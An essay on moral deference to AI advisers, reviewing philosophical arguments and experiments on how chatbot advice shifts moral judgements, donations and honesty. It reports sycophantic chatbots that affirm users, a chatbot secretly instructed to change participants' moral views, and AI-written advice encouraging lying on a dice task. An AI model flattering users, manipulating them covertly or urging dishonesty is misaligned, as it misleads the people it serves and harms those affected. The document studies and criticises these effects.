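David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that we ought to minimise the risk of doing wrong, at least when other things are equal. This duty sometimes requires us to defer to someone who is a better judge than we are. Enoch agrees that deference seems fishy, and he thinks this is because we expect moral judgements to come with certain emotions. We want people to be upset by the wife's ruin itself, but someone who defers may be responding only to being told that silence is wrong.

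To take invented figures, suppose Dana judges 70 out of 100 moral questions correctly and her adviser judges 85 correctly. She would act wrongly 30 times if she followed her own judgement, but only 15 times if she always deferred. Many of the 15 extra wrongs she would commit by not deferring would harm someone like the wife, who might reasonably object to losing her savings so that Dana can develop her own moral understanding.

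Deferring also makes Dana wrong in some cases that she would have got right. For simplicity, assume that each question has two possible answers and that she and the adviser make their mistakes independently. Over 1,000 questions they would disagree 360 times. Deferring in these cases would correct 255 of her mistakes and introduce 105 new ones, leaving her with 150 fewer.

*Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (Reisner and Van Weelden, 2015) challenges pessimists with the case of Gillian, who is shipwrecked on a dangerous island and has to make moral decisions quickly. She can carry a device that displays a moral expert's verdicts on her glasses, or take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning, so that she immediately reaches the conclusions she would have reached after long reflection. Pessimists seem committed to recommending the pill. But if she would be right 78 times in 100 with the pill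 and 85 times with the device, she would make seven more wrong decisions in every 100 by choosing the pill.

### Checking the adviser

Enoch's argument helps Dana only if she can tell that her adviser is the better judge. But as McGrath points out, she can check a moral adviser's answers only by using her own moral judgement.

If Dana marked the adviser's answers against her own, she could badly misjudge it. On the figures above, they would agree on 64 questions in 100, so it would score 64. An adviser that was never wrong would score only 70, because it would disagree with her whenever she was mistaken, while one that always repeated her view would score 100.

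| Adviser | Right answers in 100 | Answers Dana would mark as right |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100 | 70 |
| Right 85 times, with independent mistakes | 85 | 64 |
| The same adviser, but echoing Dana in a random half of cases | 77.5 | 82 |
| Always echoes Dana | 70 | 100 |

As an adviser echoes a user's moral views more often, it looks more reliable to her but becomes less so. A sycophantic chatbot's long record of apparently good advice may therefore be a reason to trust it less.

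Sliwa replies to McGrath that Dana can't independently check her own moral judgement either, so the lack of a check is no reason to prefer her own view. This is true, but Enoch's argument requires a reason to prefer the adviser's. Sliwa thinks such reasons are easy to find, because we need only some ground to think a person reliable on the question. The couple planning the wedding know that their friend has nothing to gain and has been sensible before. Dana knows much less about how the chatbot reaches its answers, and its owner may profit from pleasing her.

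Howell suggests testing an adviser on questions we can judge well and then trusting it on others. We can also take other people's word that an adviser is reliable, as we do with scientists. The first method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the others. That is uncertain for a chatbot, which may handle a textbook dilemma well but overlook a relevant detail, such as a loan, in a family quarrel. The second method has a similar problem, because whoever tested the adviser also had to decide which answers were right.

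Fritz describes Enoch's example of a better check. Enoch's emotions easily sway his judgement about military action, while a colleague thinks about it more carefully. They have often disagreed at first, and Enoch has later come to agree with the colleague. He is still relying on his own judgement, but at a calmer moment. The check works only if reflection changed his mind. If Dana argued with a persuasive chatbot every evening and usually agreed with it by midnight, she would have learned little about which of them was right.

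Even an accurate overall record can mislead her, because she won't ask about everything. Suppose she feels sure about 70 questions in 100 and is right about 55 of them, and feels unsure about the other 30 and is right about 15. The adviser is right about all 70 of the first group but only 15 of the second. It is still right 85 times overall, and she is still right 70 times. But if she asks only when she is unsure, deferring doesn't help her, because she and the adviser do equally badly on those questions. To benefit, she would have to ask about the questions she feels sure about.

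Shared mistakes also make agreement less reassuring. About 7% of the answers Dana and the adviser agree on are wrong if they make their mistakes independently, compared with about 18% if the adviser errs only where she does. A second opinion helps most when it comes from someone who makes different mistakes, and two chatbots trained on much the same writing may make the same ones.

Fritz points out that someone who learns of a disagreement can become less confident or suspend judgement without adopting the other view. Most plausible forms of pessimism allow both responses. If the chatbot disagrees with Dana about the loan, she can treat this as a reason to think again or to phone her aunt.

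### Deferring once and deferring habitually

In *Against Moral Deference*, Covaci (2019) argues that it is a mistake to look at single cases of deference. Asking once whether to warn the wife does Dana little harm. Asking every time is bad to the extent that it replaces practical deliberation (working out what to do), because Dana then neither uses nor develops the ability to deliberate. Covaci thinks this counts against deferring, though other considerations can outweigh it.

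Covaci accepts that her argument extends beyond morality to cases like letting an app choose one's career, which also gives a person less practice at deciding. The argument is therefore less useful for explaining why Google Morals seems worse than Google Maps, unless finding a restaurant involves too little deliberation to matter. It is more useful for deciding how to use a chatbot, since it implies that Dana could ask about an unusually hard case and still work out the ordinary ones for herself.

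The benefit Enoch identifies also grows with the habit of deferring. On the figures above, deferring on one question prevents 0.15 wrongs on average, and deferring on 100 prevents 15. So the more often Dana deferred, the more she would protect other people and the less practice she would get. She needs that practice partly to supervise the adviser. If the developer released a new version that was right only 60 times in 100, Gary would keep obeying it, whereas someone who still thought about moral questions might notice the change. Experiments would be needed to find out whether frequent users do lose their skill.

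### When the adviser gives reasons

Howell counts a belief as deferential only while someone else's belief sustains it. If the chatbot points out that the wife doesn't know about the gambling, and Dana sees for herself why that matters, she is no longer deferring. *Moral testimony* (Hills, 2019) distinguishes transmission, which gives the listener second-hand knowledge, from propagation, which gives her knowledge of her own. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* similarly argues that testimony can give a listener moral understanding when her existing beliefs and thoughts play a significant part in how she takes it in.

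Most of the pessimists' objections are much weaker in such cases. Dana can understand why she should warn the wife and recognise the same reason when her brother sells the car. She makes the decision herself, and she can contribute to other people's moral thinking because she can tell them more than what the chatbot said. McGrath's puzzle doesn't arise, because Dana isn't treating anyone as an authority on moral facts. Howell's objection still partly applies, because a person can follow an argument and not care about its conclusion.

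The problem of reliability also remains, because Dana can weigh only the reasons she has in mind. If the chatbot mentions her brother's shame, his trust in her and his promise to stop gambling, she may weigh all three carefully and still keep quiet because nothing reminded her of the loan. Sliwa adds that further thought can be a mistake for someone who asked for advice because she suspected her own bias. If Dana wants to stay silent, a list of considerations lets her pick the ones that favor silence, which a plain "warn her" would not.

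Whether she does better by weighing reasons than by deferring depends on how well she can tell good reasons from bad ones. If, in the 360 disagreements from the earlier example, the adviser's reasons persuade her in 80% of the cases where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, she does wrong on 117 of the 1,000 questions, compared with 150 if she always defers and 300 if she never asks. But if its reasons persuade her half the time whether it is right or wrong, she does wrong on 225, which is worse than if she always defers.

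## How one conversation changes a moral judgement

Experiments can help show whether people weigh a chatbot's reasons or defer to its verdict. In most of them, researchers randomly give people advice for or against an act and then ask whether the act is right. Because the advice is assigned at random, a large gap between the two groups' answers shows that it affected their judgement.

### The trolley problem

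In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They did this in December 2022, two weeks after its release. Some of its answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. They then recruited 1,851 people in the United States, showed each person one of these answers, and asked them to judge one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people would divert the trolley but not push the stranger.

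Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser. The analysis includes only the 767 people (41%) who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

Among people who knew the advice about the bridge came from ChatGPT, 63% thought it right to push the stranger when the advice favoured the sacrifice, compared with 25% when the advice opposed it. For the "moral adviser", the figures were 72% and 17%. The majority view therefore depended on which advice people read. The advice also shifted judgements about the switch.

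These gaps probably overstate the effect on an average reader, because the analysis leaves out people who forgot the advice, and they are likely to be the ones it influenced least. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether the advice for the sacrifice had a larger effect than the advice against it.

Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without the advice. That figure alone doesn't prove they were mistaken. In the bridge case, ChatGPT's advice produced a gap of 38 percentage points between the two groups. If the groups had started from the same point and moved 19 points each in opposite directions, the advice would have changed only about 19% of answers, close to the 20% of participants who said it had changed theirs.

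Better evidence comes from the judgements people thought they would have made without advice. These imagined judgements still differed according to the advice, though they would have been much the same in both groups if people had correctly discounted its influence. The gap shrank detectably in only one of the four comparisons, the one for the moral adviser's advice about the bridge. Participants were less confident about others than about themselves, and only 67% said that the others would have made the same judgement without advice.

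If Dana had to testify in the wife's lawsuit about whether the chatbot changed her decision, her honest answer might therefore be wrong.

### Advice without reasons

ChatGPT usually explained its advice, so its arguments might have persuaded people. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this in May 2023 by deleting the arguments from some answers. By then ChatGPT no longer took a side on the trolley problem, so they reused the answers from December. The experiment covered only the bridge version and included 1,269 people who correctly identified their adviser and the advice. The table gives the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

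| Advice | In favour of pushing | Against pushing | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |

Neither the reasons nor the identity of the adviser made a statistically significant difference. People found advice more plausible when it came with reasons, but they were no more likely to follow it.

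Krügel and colleagues suggest that people welcome any advice about a dilemma because it spares them a distressing choice, and look for a justification afterwards. Participants who had followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice rated its plausibility 4.31 out of 6, while those who had followed the same advice attributed to a "moral adviser" rated it 3.79. But participants rated ChatGPT lower than the moral adviser as a moral authority. Krügel and colleagues think that people who couldn't justify their choice by the adviser's authority persuaded themselves that the argument was good. *Justification optional*, the published version of the paper, says only that advice "might" offer an easy escape.

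The caution is sensible, because they never measured whether people felt distressed beforehand or relieved afterwards. In two studies with 1,925 participants in total, Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that people who especially fear making mistakes were more open to advice from both experts and ChatGPT, which fits the idea of advice as an escape. But Ikeda also found that advice had less influence on decisions based on negative emotions, a standard example of which is horror at pushing someone to his death. This fits the explanation poorly, because people should be most eager to escape the most distressing choices.

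### Everyday dilemmas

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave participants in Britain everyday moral problems. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked their answer on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the advice, which was four sentences long.

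The first study tested whether people follow the advisers they trust most. In it, 189 people read either selfish or generous advice on six dilemmas, attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT but followed both equally.

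In the second study, 490 people first judged a dilemma and then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give half of them useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the chatbot recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Then everyone read sensible advice on the original dilemma, supposedly from AdviceAI, and judged it again.

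People who had seen the absurd answers thought much less of AdviceAI, but this didn't detectably weaken its influence. Selfish advice moved judgements by about 18 points whether people had seen absurd answers or good ones. Generous advice moved judgements by 11 points after absurd answers and 6 after good ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

So respect for the adviser didn't seem to be why people followed advice. They might instead have found the reasons convincing. The third study tested this with 663 participants, using only selfish advice. One group read the usual reasons for taking the higher price. Another read a recommendation without reasons, followed by a neutral restatement of the dilemma so that the text was equally long. A third read absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for only $200.

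The bare recommendation moved judgements about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the good reasons moved them about 10, but the difference was not statistically significant. The absurd reasons moved judgements about 7 points in the other direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough", and stop when they notice something obviously wrong with it.

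This is good evidence that the supplied reasons added little, but weaker evidence that people were deferring. A participant told to take the higher price could see for herself that $300 is more than $200, and might have decided that the extra money mattered more than she had first assumed. She would then have weighed a reason that the advice didn't mention. A better test would use a dilemma with an important consideration that most people overlook. If people weigh reasons, advice that points out the consideration should persuade them much more than a bare verdict does.

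The third study adds to the evidence that people don't notice the influence of advice. All three groups were about equally likely to say they would have given the same answer whatever AdviceAI recommended, even though its advice had moved them in different directions.

### When the chatbot disagrees

A shift of a few points on a scale may not change anyone's verdict. In Japan, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) counted how many people switched sides in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*. They asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about both versions of the trolley problem. Each person then watched a recording of ChatGPT producing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud, and answered again.

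Overall, 32% reversed their judgement about the switch and 37% reversed their judgement about the bridge. The rates were higher among the older group.

| | Switch | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23% | 32% |
| Older adults | 39% | 41% |

The age difference in reversals was not quite statistically significant, but older adults moved significantly further along the scale on the switch problem. Age may not be the cause, since 84% of the younger group had used a language model before, compared with only 12% of the older group. Within the older group, people who reversed their answer about the bridge tended to score lower on tests of cognitive ability.

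People who had found a problem difficult were more likely to reverse their answer, which fits the idea that advice offers relief from a hard choice. Trust in AI didn't predict who would do so. This agrees with Landes and colleagues' finding that people can follow a chatbot they have a low opinion of.

Tamura and colleagues had no comparison group that simply answered twice or heard the same argument from a person, so their study does not show that ChatGPT's arguments changed a third of the participants' minds. Some people might have changed their answer anyway, particularly after an experimenter reminded them of it and showed them an argument against it. The scale also had six points and no neutral middle, so a move from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as a full reversal.

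### Apologising after a quarrel

A chatbot can also affect someone's moral views by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being the person in a quarrel whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight exchanges with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Afterwards, everyone rated on a seven-point scale how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

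| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or neutral wording | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a human or AI label | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, discussed live | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who received sycophantic replies with people who received non-sycophantic ones. For real quarrels, willingness to repair the relationship fell by about half a point on the seven-point scale. This effect was smaller than for quarrels people had only read about, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

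Neither a warm tone nor labelling the reply as human-written changed these effects significantly, but the effects were stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. People who ask a chatbot because they want a neutral opinion may therefore be especially susceptible to flattery.

One possible explanation is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, a pattern Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in an exploratory analysis in their preprint. Similarly, Dana's chatbot gave loyalty to her brother as the reason for silence and left out what his wife stood to lose.

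The experiments don't show how much of the gap is due to sycophancy, because no participants rated their quarrel without talking to a chatbot. The sycophantic replies may have made people less willing to apologise, or the other replies may have made them more willing. The ratings also measure only intentions, and many people who say they are willing to apologise never do, while some apologise after insisting that they were right.

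### Trusted advisers and unchanged donations

People often think highly of chatbots' moral advice. In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than that of The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times. These ratings reflect readers' impressions and can't show that the advice is better or that anyone would act on it.

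*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people's opinions of an adviser with what they did with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some decided without advice. About 150 of the 572 participants acted as the human advisers.

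People found ChatGPT more convincing than the human advisers and rated its trustworthiness 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.35 for the humans. Landes and colleagues found that people trusted a human more, but they attached different labels to the same text, whereas these advisers wrote their own. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers only 65. The humans were also strangers taking part in an online study, and only 64% of the people they advised believed they were talking to a human. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare against a sister or a priest.

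The average donation was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. The paper's title says that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, but the study was too small to establish that. Its figures are compatible with ChatGPT having reduced the average donation by up to about £10 or raised it by up to about £1. A £10 reduction would be a third of what people gave without advice.

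Still, the effect was much smaller than one might expect from the ratings. This may be partly because ChatGPT mostly agreed with people. It affirmed the person's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged only £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues conclude that it had adapted to the people it was talking to.

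This explains why the two kinds of adviser had similar effects. It may also explain why neither made a clear difference compared with no advice, since an adviser who approves of someone's plan gives them little reason to change it. The amount people planned to give beforehand accounted for roughly two thirds of the variation in what they gave.

### Advice that made people less honest

Other experiments have found that AI advice can change behaviour when money is at stake. For *Corrupted by Algorithms* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. They could earn 50p for each point they reported, though the researchers paid only one in ten of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but honest reports from a group should average about 3.5.

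Before reporting, most participants read a short text encouraging them either to be honest or to claim a higher number. Other people wrote some of the texts, and GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, wrote the rest. The table gives the average number reported by participants who didn't know whether a person or GPT-J wrote their text.

| Advice | Written by a human | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
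| Encouraging honesty | 3.92 | 4.00 |
| Encouraging dishonesty | 4.58 | 4.59 |

People who read no advice reported an average of 3.98. Advice to lie therefore raised the average by about 0.6 points, worth 30p, while advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference.

### Why the dice and donation results differ

One difference is that the dice advice pushed people in a fixed direction. In the donation study, Maier and colleagues told ChatGPT to discuss the decision but didn't tell it what to recommend. If ChatGPT encouraged generous people to be generous and cautious people to be cautious, the average would hardly change. The trolley experiments, the laptop dilemmas and the staged quarrels also controlled the direction of the advice, and all found an effect.

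The other difference is that people could earn money by following the dishonest advice. Leib and colleagues note that such advice may also let people break a rule without thinking worse of themselves, and may make them feel that they share responsibility with the adviser. Honest advice had no such benefit, and following it meant giving up money. When the advisers in the donation study named an amount, it was on average about £10 more than people gave after talking to ChatGPT, so following that advice would often have cost them money too.

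If self-interest is the explanation, selfish advice should generally move judgements more than generous advice, as it did in the second laptop study. But people in these studies tended to start on the generous side of the scale, which left more room to move towards the selfish end. There is also evidence that generous advice can work. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment with economic games in which human advice led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did.

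Advice can change what people do as well as what they think. In the dice experiment in *Corrupted by Algorithms*, people changed their behaviour when money was at stake. Calling it right to push an imaginary stranger requires no sacrifice, but acting on advice sometimes does, and advice plausibly changes behaviour less when the sacrifice is larger. Comparing the dice experiment with the donation study can't confirm this, because the two differ in too many other ways.

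Trust might also matter more when the chatbot itself asks for money. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), a chatbot represented a charity, and each additional point of trust in it was associated with a €0.97 larger donation. This is a correlation, so people already inclined to give may have found the chatbot more trustworthy.

An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating the donation study with one chatbot told to argue for keeping the money and another told to argue for giving it away. If only the direction of the advice matters, both should change donations by similar amounts. If people mainly want permission to be selfish, the first should have a much larger effect. For now, the fixed direction seems to better explain why the donation study found so little effect, because it also fits the trolley experiments, in which advice shifted judgements in either direction and participants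 had nothing to gain.

A chatbot that usually sides with the user could do harm that a study of average donations would miss. Suppose Dana is inclined to keep her brother's secret but feels uneasy about it, and the chatbot tells her she is right to keep it. A researcher who compared her verdict before and after the conversation would record no effect. But she might have changed her mind the next morning if the chatbot hadn't reassured her.

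## How repeated exposure could change a person's moral views

Someone who asks a chatbot about family, money and work every few days gets over a hundred answers a year. If each one shifts her moral views slightly in the same direction, she could end up with a different outlook. But if she returns to her old views between conversations, the answers may have little lasting effect. Most experiments end after a single conversation, so they can't show which is more likely. Two experiments from 2026 included a follow-up with participants two weeks later.

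### Arguing from rules or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules (deontology), such as a rule against harming innocent people, and the other for whatever had the best overall consequences (utilitarianism).

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person discussed all 20 with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and gave a verdict after each discussion. They had about 49 exchanges each, or two to three per dilemma. Two weeks after that, they judged the same dilemmas again without a chatbot.

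Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may feel strongly about causing harm, or may care little about how many people survive. Counting how often people accept a harmful act would not show which of these inclinations had changed. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) measured the two separately using process dissociation, a method Lyu and colleagues also used.

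The method compares two kinds of dilemma. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver who can avoid hitting a young mother and her child only by swerving into an old woman. This dilemma is "incongruent" because an aversion to causing harm favours staying on course, but concern for the outcome favours swerving. In the "congruent" version, a group of children replaces the old woman, and both inclinations oppose swerving.

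Let U be the probability that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer, and D the probability that aversion to harm decides it when concern for outcomes does not. Then:

- in congruent dilemmas, she rejects harm with probability U + (1 − U) × D
- in incongruent dilemmas, she rejects harm with probability (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by (1 − U) gives D. Suppose Ann rejects harm in 9 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of 10 incongruent ones. Her U is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her D is 0.5 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83. The table compares her with someone else.

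| | Rejects harm, congruent | Rejects harm, incongruent | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Ann, after two changed answers | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |

Ann and Ben accept the same number of sacrifices in the incongruent dilemmas, but both of Ann's inclinations are stronger than Ben's. The last row shows that Ann's U halves if a chatbot persuades her to reject harm in two more incongruent dilemmas, although she may care about outcomes as much as before.

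Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task to do at the same time lowered their utilitarian inclination (U) but not their deontological inclination (D), while encouraging empathy raised D but not U. These results support treating the two as separate. But Ludwig and colleagues note that what D measures is less clear, since it may reflect either an emotional aversion to harm or a considered principle.

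Lyu and colleagues report both inclinations in standardised units, in which zero is close to the average.

| Chatbot and inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based chatbot: aversion to harm (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based chatbot: concern for outcomes (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Consequence-based chatbot: aversion to harm (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
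| Consequence-based chatbot: concern for outcomes (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other roughly unchanged. Just after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in aversion to harm and 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. With a difference of 0.53, about 70% of the higher-scoring group would score above the other group's average.

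After two weeks, participants retained about 72% of the increase in aversion to harm and about 81% of the increase in concern for outcomes. Lyu and colleagues conclude that participants had internalised the arguments, but participants may simply have remembered their answers. They judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, and someone who decided after a long discussion that the driver should swerve might say so again to be consistent. New dilemmas in the final stage would have better tested whether their moral outlook had changed.

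The first experiment also had no group that answered the questions three times without talking to a chatbot. Lyu and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, so the gap between the two groups is good evidence that the chatbots had an effect. But it doesn't show how far either chatbot moved people compared with answering the questions again. All the discussion took place in one stage of the study, so the experiment shows how long the effect of a lot of argument lasts, but not the effect of a little argument every week.

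### From dilemmas to policies

Lyu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 274 Americans, including a group that used no chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised aversion to harm by 0.77 standard deviations, and the consequence-based one raised concern for outcomes by 0.67. This time the rule-based chatbot also lowered concern for outcomes, by 0.75. The method may partly explain this decrease, as in the last row of Ann's table.

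Everyone then imagined that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including free choice on abortion, compulsory vaccination, tighter gun restrictions, the death penalty and torture of terrorists. They used seven-point scales to rate how much they agreed with each policy and how likely they were to vote for it. Neither chatbot had discussed politics with them.

Only the rule-based chatbot had a detectable effect. By increasing aversion to harm, it appeared to lower agreement with 10 of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11. Most of the estimated reductions in agreement were between 0.2 and 0.5 points, and the largest was for abortion.

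Lyu and colleagues estimated these effects indirectly, by combining how much the chatbot changed people's aversion to harm with how strongly that aversion predicted opposition to each policy. They randomized only which chatbot people used, so the aversion may not be what causes the opposition. For example, people who are averse to harm may oppose abortion for other reasons, such as religion. An indirect effect can also appear when the two groups support a policy equally on average, so it is weaker evidence than a difference in support would be.

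Oddly, the same chatbot seems to have turned people against both abortion rights and the death penalty. Lyu and colleagues had predicted something like this. They think people who worry about causing harm see a new policy as a risky act and prefer to leave things alone. Or people who had just spent a long session rejecting proposals may have kept rejecting them. Participants rated the policies right after the dilemmas, so the experiment can't show whether this caution would have lasted until an election.

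### Making people stricter or more lenient

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used milder and more familiar wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. In Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral eight such acts were, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment each act deserved.

Participants rated four of the acts and spent five minutes discussing each one with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds. It tried to make participants who had rated the act above 5 more lenient, and those who had rated it below 5 stricter. It did this mainly by asking questions and raising considerations, such as the pressure the manager was under. After rating the other four acts, they chatted about something neutral, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants rated each act again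 straight after the chat, and 47 of them rated the acts once more about two weeks later.

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over time, but the ratings at two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation.

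Overall, the chatbot only slightly changed how much punishment people recommended, and the change was gone two weeks later. Perhaps people came to see the manager's favouritism as worse without thinking that anyone should do more about it. Another possible reason is that the chatbot's instructions mentioned only immorality, not punishment. There was one exception. When the chatbot had argued for strictness, people recommended significantly more punishment after two weeks but not immediately, which is hard to explain.

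A larger concern is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway because of regression to the mean. Someone who gives the manager an 8 on an irritable day will probably give a lower number the next time, whether or not a chatbot has argued with her.

Teng and colleagues say they ruled out drift by looking at acts that had similar starting ratings but were followed by a neutral chat. Those ratings did not change during the five minutes, so drift doesn't explain the immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, however, the high ratings in the neutral condition fell, while those for the acts people had discussed stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this to mean that the persuasion lasted, but it also means that the gap between discussed and undiscussed acts narrowed. Their check doesn't compare the total change from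 the first rating to the last for discussed and undiscussed acts with similar starting ratings, which would be the most useful comparison. The experiment is therefore good evidence of a shift on the day, but weaker evidence of how much of that shift was still due to the chatbot two weeks later.

The comparison with neutral chats also can't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of thinking about the case. People might moderate their view after thinking about a manager's motives for five minutes, even without any persuasion, and a conversation about cats doesn't prompt them to do that thinking.

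Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. They infer this because participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing. But someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change her mind and still like it as much as a neutral one. A better test would have been to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

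### Arguments, repetition and other people's opinions

Repeated advice might change someone's moral views in several ways, of which argument is the most respectable. If the chatbot's arguments convince Dana that loyalty should come before honesty, she should be able to explain why and apply the idea to a case she has never discussed. But in the experiments with single conversations, recommendations without reasons influenced people about as much as recommendations with them, which casts some doubt on whether argument is the main process.

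Repeated exposure may change a person's moral views without any argument. In a study published in 2023, the psychologists Raunak Pillai, Lisa Fazio and Daniel Effron texted people headlines about corporate wrongdoing over 15 days. Afterwards, people judged the wrongdoings they had read about repeatedly to be less unethical than new ones. The study did not test advice, since the messages only described bad behaviour. If the effect carries over to chatbots, one that often mentions lies told to protect a relative might make such lies seem more ordinary, even if it never recommends them.

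A chatbot's answers might also change what Dana believes other people think. Because the chatbot learned from human writing, she could take "loyalty comes first" as a report of what most people would say. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions about people's incomes, reoffending and dating, then saw several AI advisers' predictions. They switched their answers most often when the advisers all agreed. The questions had factual answers, and participants switched less often on the more sensitive topics than on income. Someone who puts a moral question to three chatbots may be similarly swayed when they agree, even if all three are making the same mistake.

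Pressure of this kind may wear off quickly. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which people changed their opinions to match those of others, but the change lasted no more than three days. They suggest that influence from AI lasts longer. However, people in that experiment were rating how attractive faces looked, and Teng and colleagues' own study did not compare the chatbot with a human persuader.

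### Hearing that you are right

Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make people surer that they were right in a quarrel. The evidence so far doesn't clearly show that months of such agreement make people's existing views more extreme.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, which included sharing money with a stranger, contributing to a common fund and forecasting the stock market. People first said which way they were leaning. Some discussed the decision with a chatbot before choosing, and the others chose without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who used the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those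 who did not. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral decisions.

Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite, that people would move further apart. People probably moved closer together because even a flattering chatbot mentions some things they hadn't considered. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot even more sycophantic, people moved closer together by a smaller amount, but they didn't end up detectably further apart than people without a chatbot. However, each conversation concerned a separate decision, and a person whose chatbot tells her for months that she is right about her brother may react differently.

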